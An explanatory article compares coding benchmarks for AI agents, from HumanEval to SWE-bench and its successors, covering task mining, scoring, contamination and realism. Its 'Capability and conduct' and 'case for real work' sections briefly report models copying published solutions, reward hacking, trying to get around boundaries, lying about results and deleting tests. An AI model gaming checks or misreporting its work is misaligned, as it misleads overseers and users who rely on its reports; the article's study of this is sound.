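# Testing AI Systems on Real Software Engineering Work Instead of Synthetic Benchmarks

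## What does it mean to test an AI on real software work?

Companies that build large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, test how well the models program by giving them tasks and running the code they write. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a rule for scoring them. Some benchmarks use synthetic tasks, which are short problems invented for the test by a person or a machine. Others use work that somebody needed done. For example, a task might consist of a bug that a user reported in a working program, the program's code at the time, and a check on the fix. Researchers disagree about which kind of benchmark better predicts how well a model will work for developers.

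### Repositories, issues and tests

A handful of volunteers might maintain a recipe program whose code sits in a repository, a folder that also keeps the history of every change. A cook halves a cake recipe and finds that the program rounds half an egg down to zero. She describes the fault on the project's public page in a report called an issue, which can also be used to request a new feature. A volunteer rewrites the line that does the rounding and records the change in a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and what to replace them with. He submits the patch as a pull request, a proposal that the maintainers (the developers who decide what enters the project) read and then merge or refuse. He includes a unit test, a few lines of code that use the program to halve one egg and report a failure unless the answer is 0.5. The test fails on the old code and passes on the new code.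 The project keeps the test, so anyone who later breaks the halving will find out at once.

An AI system can take the volunteer's place. A language model on its own only produces text, so developers put it inside a harness, which is software that repeatedly gives the model instructions, runs the commands it writes and returns the output. A model working in this loop is called an agent. An agent fixing the egg bug might search the repository for the word "scale", open two files, edit a line and run the tests. The result depends on both the model and the harness, and Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*, a public ranking, compares harnesses as well as models.

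### A synthetic task beside a real one

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) presented HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems they wrote by hand. One problem asks for a function, `incr_list`, that adds 1 to every number in a list. The model receives the function's name, a one-sentence description and two worked examples, one of which turns [1, 2, 3] into [2, 3, 4]. A correct answer is one line long. Codex, a model the team had trained on public code, solved this problem in about 90% of attempts, but it solved another, which asks for a function to undo a simple scrambling of letters, in only 0.5%. With one attempt per problem, it solved 28.8% of the whole set.

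Because a model's output varies between attempts, Chen and colleagues also estimated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. They sampled n = 200 attempts at each problem, counted the number c that passed, and computed 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n all fail. A problem that the model solves in 20 of 200 attempts therefore scores 10% at k = 1 and about 66% at k = 10. Codex reached 70.2% with 100 attempts per problem, so a HumanEval score means little without the number of attempts allowed.

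A month later, *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena et al., 2021) introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems). Crowdworkers who knew basic Python wrote its 974 beginner-level problems and three test cases for each. The largest model in the study found solutions to 59.6% of the problems.

An issue from Django, a widely used Python toolkit for building websites, was titled "UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames". A username could end in an invisible line break and still pass the check. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reprints the human-written fix, or gold patch. The pattern used to check names ended in a dollar sign, which in Python matches both the end of a text and the position just before a final line break. The patch replaced the dollar sign with `\Z`, which matches only the very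 end, on two lines of one file. This takes less typing than `incr_list`, but the solver has to find the check, notice that two parts of the code share the fault, and avoid breaking anything else.

The Django item is a mined task, meaning a test item built from a change that developers really made. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 mined tasks from 12 Python projects on GitHub. The table compares the typical SWE-bench task with those in earlier synthetic benchmarks, using the figures each team reported for its own benchmark.

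| | HumanEval | MBPP | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the problem | the researchers | crowdworkers | users and developers of the software |
| What the model receives | a function's name and a short description, usually with examples | usually one sentence, plus the three tests | an issue of 195 words on average, plus a codebase averaging 438,000 lines in 3,010 files |
| Size of the human solution | one short function | 6.8 lines on average | 32.8 changed lines in 1.7 files on average |
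| Tests per task | 7.7 on average | 3 | 120.8 on average |

The early scores on all three are out of date. When SWE-bench appeared in October 2023, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers had screened by hand, and companies began routinely citing scores on it when they launched models. The best score had reached 80.9% by February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting results on it because of faulty tests and leaked answers, and recommended Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, a set of longer tasks. The best score on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months; The Decoder gives the second figure as the June 2026 score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In July OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*,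 having judged about 30% of the tasks broken. Model reports from autumn 2026 rely on newer benchmarks. In September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which TechSpot describes as a test of command-line coding work, and 74.1% on DeepSWE v1.1, according to InfoQ (2026). In November Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 with 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, against 65.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 61.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) cautions that the benchmark figures in these launches are the vendors' own, and notes that OpenAI released a newer flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, eight days after Fable 5.2.

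### Capability and conduct

Every score so far comes from a capability evaluation, which measures what a system can do. A safety evaluation examines what the system does when it could cause harm or cheat. One task can serve for both. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* includes 90 tasks in which an agent must write missing tests for a real codebase. In July 2026 the company changed the data because Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 had started to look up the projects' own published solutions, over the internet or in installed packages. A capability evaluation counts a correct copied answer as a success. Whether the agent cheated depends on what its instructions allowed, since an engineer at work would be right to use an existing solution. Either way, the score no longer measures whether the model could have written the tests itself.

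Launch announcements now include both benchmark scores and claims about how models behave. In September 2026, Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 5.5 scored better than GPT-6 Astra on two coding benchmarks and tried to get around boundaries about 85% less often than past models. OpenAI said its cheaper GPT-6 models lie less about the results of their coding work. Engadget's *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models* reports these claims, which the companies make about their own products. Artificial Analysis has a heading for reward hacking (getting a high score in a way that defeats the task's purpose) next to those for cost and speed. A problem like `incr_list` leaves very little room for such behaviour, because the model writes one line and has no neighbouring files to tamper with and no long job to misreport.

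### The case for real work

The argument for real tasks is that developers routinely deal with codebases too large to read, requests that leave much unsaid, and standards set by other people, all of which require abilities that writing a short invented function doesn't test. If that is right, a model could solve every HumanEval problem and still be useless on Django, and adding ten thousand similar problems would not reveal it. Such problems would also miss some faults, because a model can only invent a success report or delete an inconvenient test when the task gives it something to report on or delete.

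Size is the easiest of the three to examine. Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the same issues with different amounts of surrounding code. The model resolved 1.96% of them when an ordinary search tool chose the files, and 4.8% when the researchers gave it exactly the files that the human had edited. When they cut those files down to the edited lines with 15 lines on either side, it resolved 5.9%. Without being shown the right place, Claude 2 missed about two thirds of the issues it could otherwise fix. But it still failed on 94% of the issues when it was shown the right place, so size was far from the only difficulty.

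Even the egg bug report is vague. The cook does not say whether half an egg should appear as 0.5 or ½, so the volunteer decides by looking at how the program prints other quantities. Scale Labs complains that benchmark builders often throw out ambiguous issues like this, which makes the test cleaner but less like a developer's job. As for standards, Scale Labs asks in its test-writing tasks that new tests follow the codebase's conventions, which a standalone function does not have.

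### The case against

A defender of synthetic tasks can accept all this and still object that a test result should have a definite meaning. Real tasks are uncontrolled, so an agent that fails on the Django issue may have misread the report, missed the file, written a bad pattern or misused its tools, and it scores zero in each case. JetBrains Research's *The Benchmark Meaning Gap* treats this as a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure. Django supplies almost half of SWE-bench Verified, so the team built three other kinds of task from Django's code: writing a method from its description, finishing a half-written one, and repairing a corrupted one. They then tested publicly available models that other groups had trained further to do well on SWE-bench. These models had improved a great deal on SWE-bench, but on the new tasks they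 showed little consistent gain over the models they started from and often did worse. The result is evidence against reading a SWE-bench score as general coding ability, at least for models tuned to the benchmark. It does not show that synthetic scores generalise any better, and the team found the same narrowness when it trained models on its own tasks.

Real tasks are also public. Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand because their model had been trained on a large share of GitHub, which already contained solutions to existing problems. But writing new problems only helps until someone publishes them. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that found a gap of 32 to 62.5% between models' performance on the HumanEval and MBPP problems most similar to their training data and on those least similar. This kind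 of exposure is called contamination, and it affects old tests whether their problems are real or invented.

The objection is strongest when it comes to grading. OpenAI points out that issues and pull requests were conversations between people, often long ones, so the description, the merged code and the tests may not match as they must in an exam question. A developer writes a test to confirm one particular change. If the volunteer's test requires 0.5 and the agent's program prints ½, the test marks a correct change wrong, which is a false rejection. Someone who invents a problem can at least state what the tests will require, though even that takes care. Austin and colleagues found vague questions in MBPP, such as one asking for "the number of squares in a rectangle", and when they cleaned up the wording and tests, their model's score on 100 problems rose from 63% to 79%.

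Some critics think mined tasks are still not realistic enough. In *Do LLM coding benchmarks measure real-world utility?*, Reiter grants that SWE-bench is far closer to developers' work than HumanEval. He objects that it checks only whether the code works, not whether it is maintainable, secure and fast, how long it takes to debug, or how well the model works with a human.

In BLOG@CACM's *Benchmarks for AI in Software Engineering*, Satish Chandra, a software engineer at Google, suggests asking of any benchmark: does it represent the work people want help with, does it leave room for improvement, has the model already seen the answers, is it cheap to run repeatedly, and is the scoring sound? He thinks most benchmarks fail at least one of these tests. Supporters of testing on real work argue that it is more representative, while critics point mostly to leaked answers and flawed scoring, and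 each side can be right about the faults in the other's preferred tests. They disagree about whether real tasks can be carefully repaired without losing what made them real. After its second retraction, OpenAI asked for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. Such items are called authored tasks when engineers write them from scratch inside a real codebase, with no earlier public solution. Authored tasks keep the large codebase and its conventions, but they are no longer work that somebody once needed done.

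### Who relies on the scores

Chandra writes in BLOG@CACM that real users' judgment of a coding product matters most, but it comes late and at some inconvenience to them, so most companies first run benchmarks to see whether a product is improving and to choose between models. Buyers rely on benchmarks too. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. He also imagines an engineering director who reorganises a team around a "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales deck without learning what the figure is based on.

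Model developers use the scores to help decide what to release and under what safeguards. OpenAI states that accurate measurement matters for "sound deployment and safety decisions", including those under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking capabilities that could cause severe harm and tying safeguards to them. OpenAI's February 2026 post describes tracking and forecasting progress in autonomous software engineering as part of that framework. Neither post gives a coding score that would stop a release, so OpenAI is claiming only that these results are one of many factors in the decision.

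Using the scores for safety decisions changes which errors are dangerous. If a test rejects correct work, the model looks weaker than it is. A buyer who believes the low score misses a good tool, but a safety team that believes it may release the model with fewer safeguards than its real ability requires. If the model has memorised the answer, it looks stronger than it is, which misleads the buyer and, if anything, makes the safety team too careful.

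## How is a repository issue turned into a scored test?

Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-bench mostly by filtering issues, fixes and tests that open-source projects had already produced. They wrote programs to collect these records and discard any that could not work as a test item. Later benchmarks add human reviewers, rewritten descriptions or newly invented work, but they still need a codebase, a request and tests that distinguish good changes from bad ones.

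### From 93,139 pull requests to 2,294 tasks

The team picked 12 projects from the most downloaded Python packages of August 2023, reasoning that popular software tends to have better documentation and more tests. Together the projects had 93,139 pull requests.

A script kept only pull requests that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that edited a file with a word like "test" in its path, which suggested that the developer had supplied a test for the fix. The script identified resolved issues from phrases such as "fixes #24" in the pull request's title, description or commit messages (the notes that developers attach to each saved change). About 12% of the pull requests met all three conditions.

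Each of these became a candidate task. Git, which stores a project's history, can restore the code as it was before the developer started work. The team built the task description from the issue's title and text, plus any comments posted before the developer's first commit, since later comments might reveal the solution. The pull request contained both the solution and the tests for checking it, so a script split it by file path. Changes to test files became the test patch, and all other changes became the gold patch.

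Old code often needs old versions of Python and other packages to run. The team read the installation guides and set up an environment by hand for each release of each project. A separate environment for every task would have been more reliable but far more work, and a single one per project would not have suited the older releases.

A program then ran each candidate's tests twice. It restored the old code, installed it, added the test patch and recorded which tests passed. Next it added the gold patch and ran the same tests again. The team dropped any candidate that failed at one of these steps, which was generally about half of them. They also dropped candidates where no test went from failing to passing, because those tests could not detect the fix.

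The team also removed candidates whose first run produced an ImportError or AttributeError, Python's messages for something it cannot find. In these cases, the tests probably relied on a function that the developer had created in the fix, and someone who has read only the issue cannot guess its name. The check missed some of these tasks. OpenAI later found one from Pylint, a tool that looks for mistakes in Python code, whose tests import a function that the issue never mentions.

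| Project | Pull requests collected | Merged, linked to an issue, with test changes | Final tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django (websites) | 16,914 | 2,880 | 850 |
| SymPy (algebra) | 11,928 | 1,897 | 386 |
| Matplotlib (charts) | 16,545 | 1,057 | 184 |
| Flask (small websites) | 2,434 | 107 | 11 |
| All 12 projects | 93,139 | 11,407 | 2,294 |

About one pull request in 40 became a task. The share was 5% for Django, 1.1% for Matplotlib and 0.5% for Flask, so Django makes up 37% of the benchmark but only 18% of the pull requests. The mix of tasks depends heavily on which projects link their issues, write tests and install without errors. The benchmark excludes work that developers merged without changing a test.

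### The scoring rule

The two runs sort the tests into groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the gold patch is in place, so they check whether a change resolves the issue. Pass-to-pass tests pass both times, so they check that a change has not broken existing behavior. Scoring excludes any test that fails after the gold patch, since the developer's solution would not pass it.

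Call the fail-to-pass tests F and the pass-to-pass tests P. For a submitted patch, let r(t) be 1 if test t passes with the patch in place, and 0 if it fails or never runs. The score for the task is the product of these values over both sets:

score = ∏ r(t), for every test t in F ∪ P

One failed test makes the product 0, so the task counts as resolved only if every test passes. A patch also scores 0 if it still can't be applied to the code after the scoring program has tried to repair its formatting. The benchmark's pass rate is the fraction of tasks resolved.

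Requiring every test to pass is better than giving partial credit, which would reward agents that fix nothing. The median solution must pass one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so an agent that changed nothing would pass 51 of the 52, or 98%.

All-or-nothing scoring hides how a patch failed. Jimenez and colleagues examined the unresolved patches from their 2023 models and found that most did not fix a single fail-to-pass test. Of these, 60 to 70% also left the existing tests passing, so they did not change any test result, while the rest broke at least one existing test. Patches that partly succeeded were less common.

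The pass-to-pass tests also have limited coverage because they come only from the test files that the original developer edited. A patch that breaks a part of the project whose tests are in another file can still score 1.

### A worked example: django-11451

A website built with Django can check logins in several ways, such as against its own table of users or against a company directory. Django calls each of these a backend. When someone supplies credentials meant for another backend, Django's standard login function, `authenticate`, can run with no username or password. Augustin reported in *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None* that the function searched the database even in that case.

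Augustin copied the function into the issue and added a comment at the point where both values might be missing, explaining that continuing from there makes a useless query. Django's issue tracker lists the report under "Cleanup/optimization". Augustin took on the job himself, and pull request 11451, which gives the task its number, resolved it.

The gold patch, which OpenAI later got GPT-5.2 to recite from memory, adds two lines:

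```python
if username is None or password is None:
    return
```

The `return` ends the function before it reaches the database. Without a username, the old function also ended without returning a user, but only after doing unnecessary work. A test that checked only the result would pass both before and after the fix, so it could not be a fail-to-pass test. At least one hidden test must therefore detect the unnecessary work, for instance by counting database queries. Django's commit message also mentions an unnecessary call to the hasher, the routine that scrambles passwords for safe storage and comparison, and a test could count those calls too.

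The position of the two lines matters. Some sites identify users by something other than a username, such as an email address, and the function has a step that looks for this value. The gold patch adds the lines after that step. If an agent put them before it, the function would still avoid the query, but everyone who logs in by email would be locked out. A pass-to-pass test of an email login would fail, and the patch would score 0.

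Another agent might follow the issue's title literally and check only for a missing username. The function would then still query the database when given a username but no password. Augustin's comment mentions both values and the gold patch handles both, so a hidden test may well cover this case. If it does, the agent scores 0 even though its patch matches the title.

### Screening by hand: SWE-bench Verified

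Someone has to read a task to judge whether it is fair, because running the tests only shows whether it works. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a review of 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks by 93 software developers experienced in Python. Three developers separately reviewed each task. They judged whether the issue gave enough information to work from and whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions, and rated the severity of each problem from 0 to 3. OpenAI dropped any task that at least one reviewer had given a 2 or a 3.

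In one SymPy task that passed the screening, the issue gives a formula that makes a function crash, and the test checks that the function now handles that formula. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for tests that might reject correct work. The screening removed 68.3% of tasks overall, leaving roughly 540. To reach a final set of 500, OpenAI included as many as it could of the tasks that would take a developer more than an hour, then chose the rest at random.

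The screening removed a larger share of long tasks than short ones. Reviewers estimated that about 22% of the original tasks would take an hour or more, but only 45 of the 500 tasks in Verified (9%) would, even though OpenAI had favoured long tasks. Larger changes probably create more opportunities for mismatches between the description and the tests. OpenAI concedes that the screening was likely too strict, and its later audit still found faulty tests among the tasks that passed.

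GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Some of that increase could come from Verified's larger share of easier tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which we would expect if the reviewers had removed impossible ones.

OpenAI and the SWE-bench team also moved the tests into Docker containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which documents the research institute's own runs, still leaves out 16 tasks that don't work reliably on its machines, some because their tests need internet access. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489, so scores published under the same name can cover slightly different sets of tasks.

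### Rewriting the request: SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI's reviewers deleted tasks with vague issues. For SWE-Bench Pro, Scale AI had people rewrite the issues instead. The company looked for pairs of consecutive commits in which the second resolved a problem, so it could include changes that had no usable issue. People then wrote a description of the problem from any available commit messages and discussions. They added a list of requirements based on the gold patch and the tests and, where necessary, the names of the functions the tests would call.

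One task comes from Open Library, a catalogue meant to have a web page for every book. The task is to add a way to fetch a book's details from Google Books when Amazon has none. The requirements state that if Google returns more than one match, the program must log a warning and skip the book. They also name the function that should do the fetching.

GPT-5 resolved 25.9% of the public tasks with these additions and 8.4% with only the rewritten description. Scale AI attributes the gap to false rejections, because without the additions an agent has to guess the particular names and behaviour that the tests expect. That is plausible, but a list of requirements also saves the agent from working out what the software should do, which is part of a developer's job. The experiment cannot show how much each effect contributes to the gap.

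The tasks are also bigger. Scale AI excluded small edits, and the average gold patch changes 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, about three times as many lines as in SWE-bench. No project may supply more than 100 tasks, so none can dominate as Django does in SWE-bench. Engineers built the environments, ran the tests repeatedly to find any that gave inconsistent results, and removed tests that were too broad or unrelated to the description.

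The 1,865 tasks come from 41 repositories and fall into three groups:

- 731 public tasks from 11 open-source repositories
- 858 tasks from 12 other open-source repositories, which Scale AI keeps private so that it can check later whether models have become too well adapted to the public ones
- 276 tasks from 18 private codebases that it bought from startups

All the open-source projects use copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. Scale AI expects this to discourage companies from training on them, though a licence cannot prevent it. The private groups offer stronger protection, but outsiders cannot check those 1,134 tasks for mistakes. This matters because OpenAI judged about 30% of the public tasks broken.

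### Collecting tasks automatically: SWE-rebench

Building environments and reviewing tasks by hand limits how many tasks a team can produce. In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) used language models for both. They downloaded about 450,000 pull requests with linked issues from more than 30,000 mainly Python repositories. They then applied filters similar to SWE-bench's and a limit of 15 changed files, which left about 153,400 candidates.

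A model read each project's installation files and wrote up to three recipes for setting up its environment. If a recipe failed, the model used the error messages to try to correct it. This produced a working recipe for at least one task in 31% of the repositories. After the usual test runs with and without the fix, 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories remained. The collection is far more varied than SWE-bench, but it leaves out projects that the model could not install.

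The automatic quality review is weaker. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model on the ratings from OpenAI's reviewers and tested it on 413 examples it had not seen. It was right 79% of the time about whether an issue was clear, but always giving the more common answer would have been right 80% of the time, since it applied to 329 of the examples. On whether the tests were fair, the model was right 67% of the time, against 56% for always giving the more common answer. The team publishes these labels so that users can filter the tasks, and admits that some tasks may be impossible to solve from the issue alone.

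The main advantage is a steady supply of new tasks. Most of the collection is meant for training, but the team selected 294 tasks from 169 repositories as a benchmark. The team records when each issue appeared, so it can mark results where the issue is older than the model, which might therefore have seen the answer. It runs every model five times in the same simple harness, which makes scores easier to compare than when each company uses its own.

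### Writing new tasks: DeepSWE and SWE-at-Scale

Engineers can write new tasks to avoid relying on ones whose answers already exist. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSWE contains 113 tasks set in 91 active open-source repositories and covers five programming languages. People wrote each task from scratch, along with tests of the software's visible behavior. These tests should accept any correct solution, whatever the agent names its functions. The task descriptions are fairly short for the amount of code they require, whereas SWE-Bench Pro describes its requirements at length.

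The engineers also wrote a reference solution for each task. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-at-Scale* that these solutions were never added to the projects, so a model cannot have learned them from the projects' public histories. AI companies have taken up the benchmark quickly. Berndt and colleagues looked at the launch reports for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon and found that DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench were the only coding benchmarks in all three.

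The tasks didn't come from user requests, so how well they represent a developer's job depends on the judgment of the people who wrote them. The set is also so small that a single task changes the score by almost one percentage point.

To generate tasks, Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model on 13,407 real bug fixes from 688 repositories, each reversed so that it turned working code into broken code. Given a file of working code, the model produces a change that should introduce a bug. The team runs the project's tests and keeps the bug only if a test that used to pass now fails. Another language model is given the change, the failing test and its output, and writes an issue as if a user had reported the problem.

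These tasks are synthetic because nobody ever encountered the bugs, but the codebases are real. The method can supply a very large number of tasks. In a trial that generated 200 changes for each of 50 files, about 47% of the changes were usable, and 88% of those were distinct. In a second version of the method, one model describes the bug in words, and another makes the change from that description without being told that it will break anything.

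The evidence that the generated bugs are realistic is harder to interpret. Three engineers compared generated bugs with real ones from SWE-bench Verified and chose which they would be more likely to encounter at work. They picked the generated bug in 55.9% of cases for the first version and 61.2% for the second. This shows that the generated bugs are plausible, but not that they occur as often as real ones.

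The generated tasks are also hard to solve. Four models resolved between 69.6% and 97.0% of Verified, but only 16.8% to 37.0% of the tasks from the second version. Chen, Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the bugs are challenging. A low pass rate could also mean that the machine-written issues leave out something the tests require. Because each bug must break an existing test, the method cannot produce bugs in code the tests do not cover. The team has tried it only on Python.

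The table compares the six routes.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Where they come from | What the route gains | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 2,294 from 12 repositories | merged pull requests, filtered by scripts | real requests in their original words | any human check that a task is fair |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 from the same 12 | SWE-bench tasks that three developers each approved | clearer issues and fairer tests | two thirds of the tasks reviewed, especially long ones |
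| SWE-Bench Pro | 1,865 from 41 repositories | commits, with descriptions and requirements written by people | larger changes, several languages, private tasks | the original wording, and outside inspection of 1,134 tasks |
| SWE-rebench | 21,336 from 3,468 repositories; 294 in the benchmark | pull requests, with environments and quality labels produced by models | variety and a supply of recent tasks | reliable checks on each task |
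| DeepSWE | 113 in 91 repositories | engineers writing new tasks and tests | no earlier public answer, tests designed for grading | a real request, and a large sample |
| SWE-at-Scale | as many as the model can generate | bugs inserted by a model trained on reversed fixes | a very large supply of new bugs | a real user, feature requests, and bugs that existing tests miss |

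## What makes a software task realistic?

A software task can be realistic in some ways and not in others. A benchmark can use a genuine bug report but leave out the people who discussed it, or it can put an invented bug in a huge old codebase and provide a colleague to answer questions. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that coding agents can replace human reviewers, treats a real origin as enough to make a task realistic. It cites SWE-bench as the most direct evidence of the agents' ability because the tasks are "real, unmodified issues".

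### Seven properties

A task has a real origin if somebody needed the work done. Fixing the missing half egg that the cook reported counts, unlike fixing a bug that a model inserted for SWE-at-Scale. Payment for the work is stronger evidence of need than a bug report, because filing a report is free.

The size and age of the codebase matter because old code is full of decisions that nobody wrote down, which makes it hard for newcomers to work on. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) work at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, they gave issues from METR's own code to outside contractors and to models. One issue called for simple comments in ten Python files. METR's maintainers needed less than five minutes for it and a contractor needed 93, while models failed in all 30 attempts. Contractors often didn't know the project's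 tools. Models did know them, but seemed to struggle with the wider context of the codebase.

A typical request, such as "Half an egg comes out as zero", leaves much unsaid. One that specifies the output format, the rounding rule and the function to change is closer to an exam question. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gathers 94 tasks from seven companies that use agents in their business, in fields ranging from technology research to human resources. It reports that such companies describe what they want loosely, with constraints that an outsider would not know about.

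A developer who gets a vague request can ask what it means. These exchanges continue after the work starts, for instance when a maintainer comments that the fix should also handle half a tin. If an agent has nobody to ask, a vague request may be less realistic than a clear one, because few developers have to guess what a request means.

A real software environment changes while a developer works in it, and some mistakes can't be undone. Another developer may merge a change to the same file, a service may go down, or a deleted record may be impossible to recover. Most benchmark tasks run in a container with a fixed copy of the code, and the effects of the agent's mistakes are deleted along with the container.

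If a score is supposed to represent software engineering as a whole, the benchmark needs to cover the range of work developers do. Besides fixing bugs, they answer questions about the code, write tests, clean up old functions, review colleagues' changes and decide what not to build. A benchmark made only of bug fixes could be realistic and still not measure how well a system does this other work.

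The last property is who decides when the work is done. In a real project, a maintainer usually decides, and looks for more than passing tests. A benchmark may rely on hidden tests, a written list of criteria or a person, and a person's scores can depend on who they are. When Kwa and colleagues had people score submissions as if reviewing pull requests, the scores of different METR maintainers correlated at 88 to 91%, while contractors' scores correlated at only 50 to 60%.

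### Paid jobs and neglected kinds of work

OpenAI built SWE-Lancer from more than 1,400 jobs on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. The review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) puts the jobs' total value at over $1 million, with single features worth up to $32,000. In the coding jobs, the agent writes the change, and end-to-end tests check whether it works by running the program as a whole. Experienced engineers verified these tests three times. In the management jobs, the model picks the best of several technical proposals and gets credit if its choice matches the original hiring manager's.

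Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, passed 26.2% of the coding jobs and 44.9% of the management jobs, which would have earned about $403,000. The review concludes that models are better at evaluating solutions than at writing them. The gap may also partly reflect guessing, since a model can choose the right answer from a list by chance but is very unlikely to write a working feature that way.

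Scale AI designed SWE Atlas to cover work that issue-based benchmarks leave out. It worried that developers would otherwise train agents to be excellent "patchers" but poor "engineers". Professional engineers wrote its 284 tasks for 18 actively maintained open-source projects. They also wrote a rubric for each task, a list of yes-or-no criteria that a language model applies to the result.

In 124 tasks, the agent answers a question that a newcomer to the codebase might ask. One question is why SimpleLogin, an email-forwarding service, sends some replies to the wrong user. GPT-5.4 started the program, created two contacts with the same reply address, sent four test replies and showed the misrouting. It still failed because the rubric also required it to show what happens when no contact matches, which it never tried.

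Another 90 tasks require the agent to write tests. The grading program runs these tests on the working code, then again after removing the logic from the function they are meant to check. Good tests must fail the second time. In one task, the broken function only returned 0. GPT-5.4 had tested a case where the correct result was also 0, so its test passed on the broken code.

The remaining 70 tasks involve refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. In one, the agent must replace two old methods in k6, a load-testing tool, with a single new one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the new method but left the old ones in place. If graders used only the tests, every model would pass 60 to 80% of the refactoring tasks. The pass rates on the rubrics were roughly 15 to 40 points lower, because tests cannot detect leftover code or duplicated logic.

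The best scores in May 2026 were 43.5% for GPT-5.4 and 41.9% for Claude Opus 4.7, a difference within the margin of error. Each model succeeded in all three attempts on only 29.2% of the tasks. Both models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so these figures no longer show what the best agents can do.

### Five benchmarks compared

In Terminal-Bench, an agent types commands to do jobs such as compiling a program, training a model or repairing a misconfigured system. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes the 89 tasks of version 2.0 as hand-crafted, each with an instruction, a container, tests and a sample solution. Version 4.0 has 66 tasks.

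The table rates Terminal-Bench, SWE-Lancer, SWE Atlas and two versions of SWE-bench on the seven properties. A "high" rating means the benchmark is close to a developer's ordinary working conditions on that property. The ratings are rough judgements based on each benchmark's design.

| Property | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Lancer | SWE Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
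| Origin | High: reported issues | High: changes from real projects | Low: experts invent the tasks | High: paid jobs | Medium: new requests, some mirroring changes the projects made |
| Codebase | High: large, long-lived projects | High: 41 maintained projects, some private | Low: usually a container prepared for the task | High: software whose owners paid for changes | High: 18 maintained projects |
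| Unsaid parts of the request | Medium: original wording, but no very vague issues | Low: added requirements and function names | Low: fully specified | Medium: jobs described for outside freelancers | High for questions and tests, lower for refactoring |
| Questions and feedback | Low: nobody to ask | Low: nobody to ask | Low: only the output of commands | Low: stored tests and decisions replace the client | Low: one request, no clarification |
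| Working environment | Low: frozen copy | Low: frozen copy | Medium: a system to install, configure and debug | Medium: tests exercise the whole program | Medium: the agent runs the program and observes it |
| Kinds of work | Low: resolving issues | Medium: fixes and features of many types | High: administration, security and data work as well as code | Medium: fixes, features and choosing proposals | Medium: questions, tests and refactoring, but no fixes or features |
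| Who decides | Low: hidden tests | Low: hidden tests | Low: tests | Medium: tests, and managers' past choices | Medium: tests, and a model applying experts' criteria |

Both versions of SWE-bench rate high on their codebases and the origin of their tasks, but mostly low on everything else. None of the five benchmarks gives the agent anyone to talk to.

### A real issue without its conversation

Scale AI points out that resolving an issue usually takes long exchanges between users, contributors and maintainers, often with screenshots and links. Suppose the volunteer first makes the recipe program print ½, and a maintainer asks for 0.5 because another program reads the output. A second cook then reports that thirds are wrong too. A mined task built from this episode contains the first cook's report, the old code, and tests for the final version. The agent has to meet the maintainer's and second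 cook's requests without having seen them.

OpenAI left vague issues out of SWE-bench Verified, and SWE-Bench Pro adds requirements to its tasks. Both changes make the tasks fairer, but they also remove the work of finding out what somebody wants. Scale AI says SWE-Bench Pro tests how well a model implements a change after receiving "significant details", rather than how well it resolves ambiguity.

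Teams also differ in how much of the supplied context they give their agents. Each SWE-bench task comes with a "hint text" of suggestions for solving the problem, which *OpenHands* (2024), an open platform for coding agents, left out of all its runs. Scores on the same real issues can therefore reflect different amounts of help.

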